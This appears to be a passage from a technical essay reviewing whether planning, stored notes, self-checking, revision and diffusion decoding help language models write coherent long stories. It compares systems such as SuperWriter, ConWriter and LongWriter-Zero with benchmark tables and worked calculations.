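These tests are informative only if little else changes. The same base model should write the same stories at about the same length, with and without the plan, notes or revision. Computation should also match, but this is harder because a system that plans, drafts and checks generates many more tokens than a single pass. Those extra tokens might help regardless of what they contain. Limpo and Alves ruled out a similar possibility for students by including a group that only listed ideas.

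For a model, an equivalent control would be notes of the same length that contain no plan. Another would be to use the extra computation to write several stories, each in a single pass, and keep the best one. Even the better studies of planned writing keep only the base model fixed and let length and computation vary.

### Outlines before the text

Outlining first predates chat assistants. As Song recounts, Plan-and-Write (2019) split story generation into planning and writing. Re3 (2022) kept longer stories coherent by prompting the model repeatedly, and DOC (2023) used a more detailed outline.

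Newer systems often divide the work among several agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. In *Agents' Room* (2024), planning agents work out elements such as the characters and the central conflict, and leave notes on a shared scratchpad for the writing agents. Before each chapter, one agent in *CreAgentive* (2025) finds relevant events from earlier chapters, and another looks up what later chapters will need, including foreshadowing. This would help with the mystery about Edmund Vane, because the model would have information about the secret marriage before it wrote Ruth's first line.

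*SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combines planning with revision. First, several agents discuss the request and agree on an outline that sets each paragraph's main ideas and word count. Then, for each paragraph, one agent lists the ideas and another writes the text, with the previous paragraph as context. Finally, a checker looks for inconsistencies and unclear passages, and an editor rewrites the paragraphs it flags. One text takes 30 to 40 model calls.

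Wu and colleagues used this system to make training examples for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to do the same work in three stages. They then trained it to prefer good plans. For each request, the model wrote five plans, four drafts of each plan and three revisions of each draft, for a total of 60 finished texts. An AI judge scored the texts, and their ranks became rewards from +2 for the top sixth to −2 for the bottom sixth. If r_ijk is the reward for revision k of draft j of plan i, the score of the plan is

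$$\hat r_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} r_{ijk}\right)$$

If a plan's four drafts average 2, 1, 1 and 0, the plan scores 1. Averaging over a dozen texts makes a bad plan less likely to score well because of one lucky draft. Since the reward for a plan depends on the finished text, it also creates an incentive to plan well that next-token training lacks.

The trained model scored 8.51 out of 10 on WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing requests, compared with 7.43 for the standard Qwen2.5-7B assistant. But Wu and colleagues also list another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 8.49 without the three stages, after training on finished answers that WritingBench's own judge had rated highly. That judge may favor a model trained on its choices, but the near tie makes the rise from 7.43 to 8.51 weak evidence for planning, because good example answers may have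 been enough to produce it. In the LongWriter experiment, Bai and colleagues also found that training a model to write a plan first made little difference.

*A Cognitive Writing Perspective for Constrained Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that a system called CogWriter beat GPT-4o by 22% on LongGenBench, which sets requirements for particular places in a long text. CogWriter did so even when it ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model that was probably a handicap. Isolating the effect of planning, though, would require comparing CogWriter with Qwen2.5-14B working alone.

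### The same model with seven methods

Song compared seven methods, four of which use outlines, on one base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The outline-based methods produced clearly better outlines, but their finished texts were not clearly better than those from a single call.

| Method | HANNA score | WriteJudge score |
|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| Single call | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| Single call, told to think step by step | 5.93 | 6.17 |
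| StoryWriter | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| CogWriter | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| Draft, feedback and revision | 5.50 | 6.06 |

*Average scores out of 10 on two sets of criteria for judging text.*

Each figure comes from only nine texts. SuperWriter's lead of 0.43 over a single call on HANNA is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.6. On the task of writing a whole ten-chapter book, where a plan should matter most, the single call scored 6.22 and SuperWriter scored 5.89. That comparison used only three texts per method.

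The experiment was also a poor test of whether a missing plan causes the loss of coherence. Every method started from an existing text instead of a short request, so the single call already had a complete plot to follow. Song switched off SuperWriter's revision stage, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored its own output. A better experiment would give each method one sentence about a locked study and a missing key, then count how many plot threads the finished story resolved.

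### Notes that the system checks

ConWriter, from Li and colleagues, is a more direct test of whether notes prevent contradictions. It turns the request into a list of scenes, writes them one at a time and keeps two records. One holds facts that should stay the same, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' attributes. The other changes with each scene and holds past events, the state of people and objects, their relationships, the timeline and unresolved questions.

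Suppose Tom is about to throw the spare key into the river. ConWriter retrieves the relevant records and works out conditions the scene must meet. The key has to be in Tom's coat beforehand and in the river afterward, and the inspector must not learn about the marriage. The model then writes a draft with these conditions in its prompt, along with hints about mistakes it tends to make.

The software adds up the violations in the draft:

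$$V = V_{\text{before}} + V_{\text{after}} + V_{\text{forbidden}} + V_{\text{other}}$$

The last term covers wider problems, such as the timeline and style. If V is zero, the scene passes. Otherwise, the model rewrites the sentences that caused the violations, and the software checks the scene again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Only scenes that pass can update the record, so a second spare key in a rejected draft never becomes a fact of the story.

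ConWriter also estimates the uncertainty of each sentence, using token probabilities when available and a rough measure of vocabulary and punctuation otherwise. It checks uncertain scenes more thoroughly, but uncertainty alone doesn't trigger a rewrite.

Li and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench, using the benchmark's original checker. They compared it with direct generation and with DOME, which uses an outline and memory but doesn't verify each scene the way ConWriter does.

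| Base model | Minimum length | Direct | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,000 words | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 12,000 words | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,000 words | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12,000 words | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3,000 words | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12,000 words | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

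*Errors per 10,000 words.*

Some of the percentages in the paper look stronger than the evidence behind them. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the paper reports a 79% reduction in error density. Judging by the densities and story lengths, the checker found only one error in each set of 20 stories, direct and ConWriter. The rate fell only because ConWriter's error was in a story of about 14,000 words, far longer than requested. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are more convincing, because its errors fell from about 10 to 1 at 3,000 words and from about 16 to 8 at 12,000.

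DOME's results suggest that an outline and stored notes aren't enough on their own. Averaged over the three models, DOME's error rate was higher than direct generation's at 3,000 words, lower at 6,000 and about the same at 12,000. A model can fail to use a note for the same reason that it fails to use an earlier chapter. ConWriter makes this less likely by giving the model the relevant notes for each scene and then checking the scene against them.

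Removing parts of ConWriter also raised its error rate. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, the rate rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing record, to 0.68 without the checks and to 0.55 without the uncertainty estimates. The reduced versions also wrote about twice as much text, for unclear reasons, so the missing part isn't the only difference between them and the full system.

Repeated correction can also cause problems. GPT-5 worked with ConWriter at 3,000 words but not reliably at 6,000 or 12,000. When the checks reported many violations, the model sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but made the story too short. Li and colleagues suggest that the corrections drew the model away from the overall task.

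### Counting the extra computation

ConWriter's improvement takes many more tokens. On five stories of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 words, it used between 3 and 13 times as many as direct generation, depending on the base model. Direct generation averaged between 10 and 27 calls per story, so the baseline wasn't strictly a single pass.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ConWriter used about eight times as many tokens. Someone could spend that budget on eight direct stories instead. At 12,000 words, each direct story had an average of 0.8 detected errors. If errors occur independently, about 45% of the stories have none, and the chance that at least one of eight is clean is

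$$1 - (1 - e^{-0.8})^8 \approx 0.99$$

Even five direct stories would include at least one clean story about 95% of the time, and would leave some of the budget for checking. If a checker could pick out the clean one, choosing the best of several direct stories might match or beat ConWriter at this length. Li and colleagues did not test this.

Generating whole drafts until one has no errors is impractical for a book. At the same error rate, a 100,000-word book would contain 6.6 errors on average, and only about one in 700 would have none. A system that checks each scene can discard a bad one and keep the other 99,000 words. This efficiency is a good reason to check as the text grows, even if the model can write consistent scenes.

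### Training a model to think first

Reasoning models can plan in their notes without outside software. *LongWriter-Zero* tests how much this helps by training the base model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning, with and without notes. The model writes several answers to each request, and three rewards score them.

The length reward is 1 for an answer within a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A shorter answer receives its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words receives 0.5. The writing reward comes from a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of texts. The format reward checks that the notes and the answer are in the right places. It also penalizes repetition, because a model could otherwise earn the length reward by writing nearly the same paragraph many times.

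For each reward, the software measures how far an answer is above or below the average for that request, in standard deviations. The final training signal gives the three equal weight:

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{writing}} + A_{\text{format}}}{3}$$

The paper reports results on WritingBench and Arena-Write. In Arena-Write, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 100 requests with those of six other models, and these comparisons produce an Elo rating like those used in chess.

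| Version of the model | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 8.04 | 668 |
| Thinks first | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Thinks first, with extra training on books and reports | 8.69 | 1,447 |

Thinking appears much more valuable on Arena-Write than on WritingBench. The lead of 553 Elo points on Arena-Write implies winning about 96% of direct comparisons, while the WritingBench score rose by only 1%. Part of the Elo gap probably comes from a weak baseline. After ordinary training on example answers, which apparently contained no notes, the same base model scored 964 on Arena-Write, closing more than half the gap.

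Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *R2-Write* that thinking had little effect on WritingBench scores. The table compares this effect with the one on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Writing, without thinking | Writing, with thinking | Mathematics, without | Mathematics, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 | 79.1 | 24.6 | 73.9 |
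| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 43.9 | 87.5 |

*Scores out of 100.*

Qwen3-8B offers the cleanest comparison because it is the same network with thinking turned on or off. The other rows compare separately trained models.

To find out why thinking helped so little, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify what the models did in their notes. The models often checked their answers and backtracked in mathematics, but in writing they mostly set goals for parts of the text and rarely checked anything. They were already planning, so a missing plan can't fully explain their weaknesses on these tasks.

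WritingBench may also fail to measure what a plan improves. It covers many kinds of writing, including advertisements and business documents, and most of them don't need to withhold information from the reader for thirty chapters. A plan could greatly improve a mystery but barely change the average score.

Longer notes don't always help. During training, the length of LongWriter-Zero's notes increased and then levelled off. According to the paper, further notes would amount to drafting whole paragraphs in advance, which brings little benefit and uses up space in the context window.

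### Revising a draft

Since the models rarely checked their drafts, Liu and colleagues trained them to. They had one model write an answer and another criticize it. The first model then rewrote the criticism as its own notes, with phrases like "Wait, I found that...", and revised the answer. Liu and colleagues kept only the revisions that raised the judge's score. A model trained on these examples learns to draft, criticize and revise within its notes before the reader sees anything.

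Reinforcement learning can encourage pointless self-criticism, so each reflection also received its own reward. A reflection earns +1 only if it identifies a real problem, proposes a suitable change and leads to that change in the final text. Otherwise it earns −1. For example, a reflection that identifies the second spare key as a problem would earn −1 if the key stayed in the story.

On WritingBench, Qwen3-8B scored 71.8 before any of this training. Training on another model's answers, followed by reinforcement learning, raised its score to 80.2. Replacing those answers with the examples of revision raised it to 82.2, and adding the separate reward for reflections raised it to 83.8. Learning to revise therefore seems to add two to four points, while better training in general adds about eight. The gain from revision is still larger than the gain from turning on ordinary thinking.

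Asking a model to criticize itself may not improve its writing. In Song's comparison, two rounds of feedback and revision produced slightly worse scores than a single call, though nine texts are too few to establish that revision does harm. A model that overlooked a contradiction while writing may overlook it again while rereading. The training in *R2-Write* avoids this problem by using criticism from a judge with explicit criteria.

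Another approach erases bad passages during generation. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, divide a model's reasoning into segments and measure the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. If a segment's entropy exceeds a threshold, the software deletes it and has the model try again from where the segment began. The threshold rises with every attempt so that the model doesn't get stuck.

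They trained this method on mathematics problems. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.4% with one erasure allowed per segment and 51.3% with five. The best competing training method reached 50.8%. Accuracy also varied with segment length. It was highest, at 52.5%, with 512-token segments and fell to 48.4% with 4,096-token segments, perhaps because a mistake can then affect more of the reasoning before the software can remove it.

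Erasure would be harder to use in fiction. In ConStory-Bench, passages with contradictions were only slightly more uncertain than other text, so an uncertainty threshold would miss many errors and might delete unusual details that a mystery depends on. Erasure also removes only the latest segment, so it can't fix a problem in chapter two that becomes obvious in chapter thirty.

*Reflection-Window Decoding*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues, gives a mathematical argument for revision. It compares a text generated token by token with the text that is most probable as a whole. Suppose a model gives one opening a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, but the most probable continuation of the first has a probability of 0.5 and that of the second has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first opening and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although the second would have led to 0.36. Revision could recover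 the more probable text, but for a novel, the most probable text is unlikely to be the best one.

### Writing in any order

A written plan lets a model decide on the ending early, and revision lets it change what it has written. Testing a system that does both can't show which matters more. Diffusion language models could help separate the two effects. A common type starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds. In each round, the network predicts the blank tokens from the text on both sides, and the software keeps some of the predictions. Such a model could write a story's ending before its first line.

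In the basic version, a token stays fixed once the software keeps it, so the model can write in any order but can't revise. Other versions can turn doubtful tokens back into blanks.

| | Tokens stay fixed | Tokens can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Left to right** | Ordinary single pass | Single pass with erasure |
| **Any order** | Basic diffusion | Diffusion that restores blanks |

Suppose diffusion models and an ordinary single-pass model were trained on the same text and given the same amount of computation. If basic diffusion resolved more threads than the single-pass model, the likely reason would be the order in which it writes words. If only the version that can turn words back into blanks did better, the ability to revise would matter more than order.

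Filling in several tokens together causes errors of its own. Suppose the missing key is equally likely to be in "Tom's coat" or "Ruth's drawer". If the model chooses the name and the place independently in the same round, half the results will be "Tom's drawer" or "Ruth's coat". A model that writes from left to right avoids this because it chooses the place based on the name it has already written. Using more rounds also reduces the problem but slows generation.

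There is little evidence on how well diffusion language models write long text. Researchers have mostly tested them on short answers, such as code and mathematics, and ConWriter, SuperWriter and LongWriter-Zero all use autoregressive models. Some diffusion models also write long text in blocks from left to right, so they would finish chapter one before starting chapter twenty. Arnon and colleagues proved that inserting text in any order can make certain artificial texts much easier to produce, but nobody has shown a similar advantage for a novel.

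### Rigid plots and seams between sections

An outline can also make a story worse. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mystery novelist who discovers an unexpected plot element mid-chapter and may need to look up forensic details, check the rest of the plot and change the plan. A system with a fixed outline can only continue with the old plan. *CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues) describes a similar problem with research reports, where a late finding may call for a different structure.

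Xiong and colleagues' system alternates between planning and writing. It divides each task into smaller ones of three types: finding information, reasoning and writing. It carries out each one as soon as everything it depends on is done, rather than finishing the whole plan first. For chapter twelve of the mystery, it might reread the scene with the key, work out who has the key now and only then plan the conversation about it. Xiong and colleagues report that their system scored better than earlier ones on both fiction and technical reports.

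*IS-CoT* (2026) puts a similar cycle of planning, writing and reflecting into a single generation, without outside software. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.08 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on a test of long writing. The two models differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cycle.

Dividing a text into sections can introduce contradictions that a single pass might have avoided. When SuperWriter writes a paragraph, its main context is the plan for that paragraph and the paragraph before it. If paragraph 3 mentions that Ruth is left-handed and the plan doesn't, the model may not have that fact when it writes paragraph 30. In a single pass, the earlier sentence would still be in the context window. A system with many steps therefore relies on its checker to find these contradictions.

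A model trained on the output of such systems can pick up their patterns. *LongWriter-Zero* criticizes synthetic examples of long writing as artificial and monotonous in structure, which is one reason its model learns from rewards instead. A novel could be consistent and still dull if every chapter had the same number of scenes and each scene did exactly what the outline required.

### A plan is also generated text

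A language model's plan for a novel can contain the same kinds of mistakes as the novel itself, because the same network writes both one token at a time. If the outline reveals a marriage in chapter four but relies on it still being secret in chapter twenty, a model that follows the outline will write a contradiction.

A 1,000-token outline is less than 1% of the length of an 80,000-word mystery, which is about 100,000 tokens. The outline's lines about the key, the alibi and the marriage are close together, so the model can compare them without having to find three sentences scattered through the book. When outlining, the model can also make decisions in a more convenient order, starting with the culprit and working back to the clues.

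A bad plan is also easy to replace, since ten outlines would take less than a tenth of the tokens in the book. If only one outline in five has a workable solution, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The model or another judge still has to recognize the good one, but it only has to read about ten pages instead of ten novels. SuperWriter's training uses the same idea when it compares five plans by the texts they lead to.

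The objection does show that autoregressive generation isn't itself the obstacle. A model can write a plan, criticize it and write a better one entirely from left to right, because none of that text has to appear in the finished book. A single pass doesn't give the model any text that it can use and then discard.
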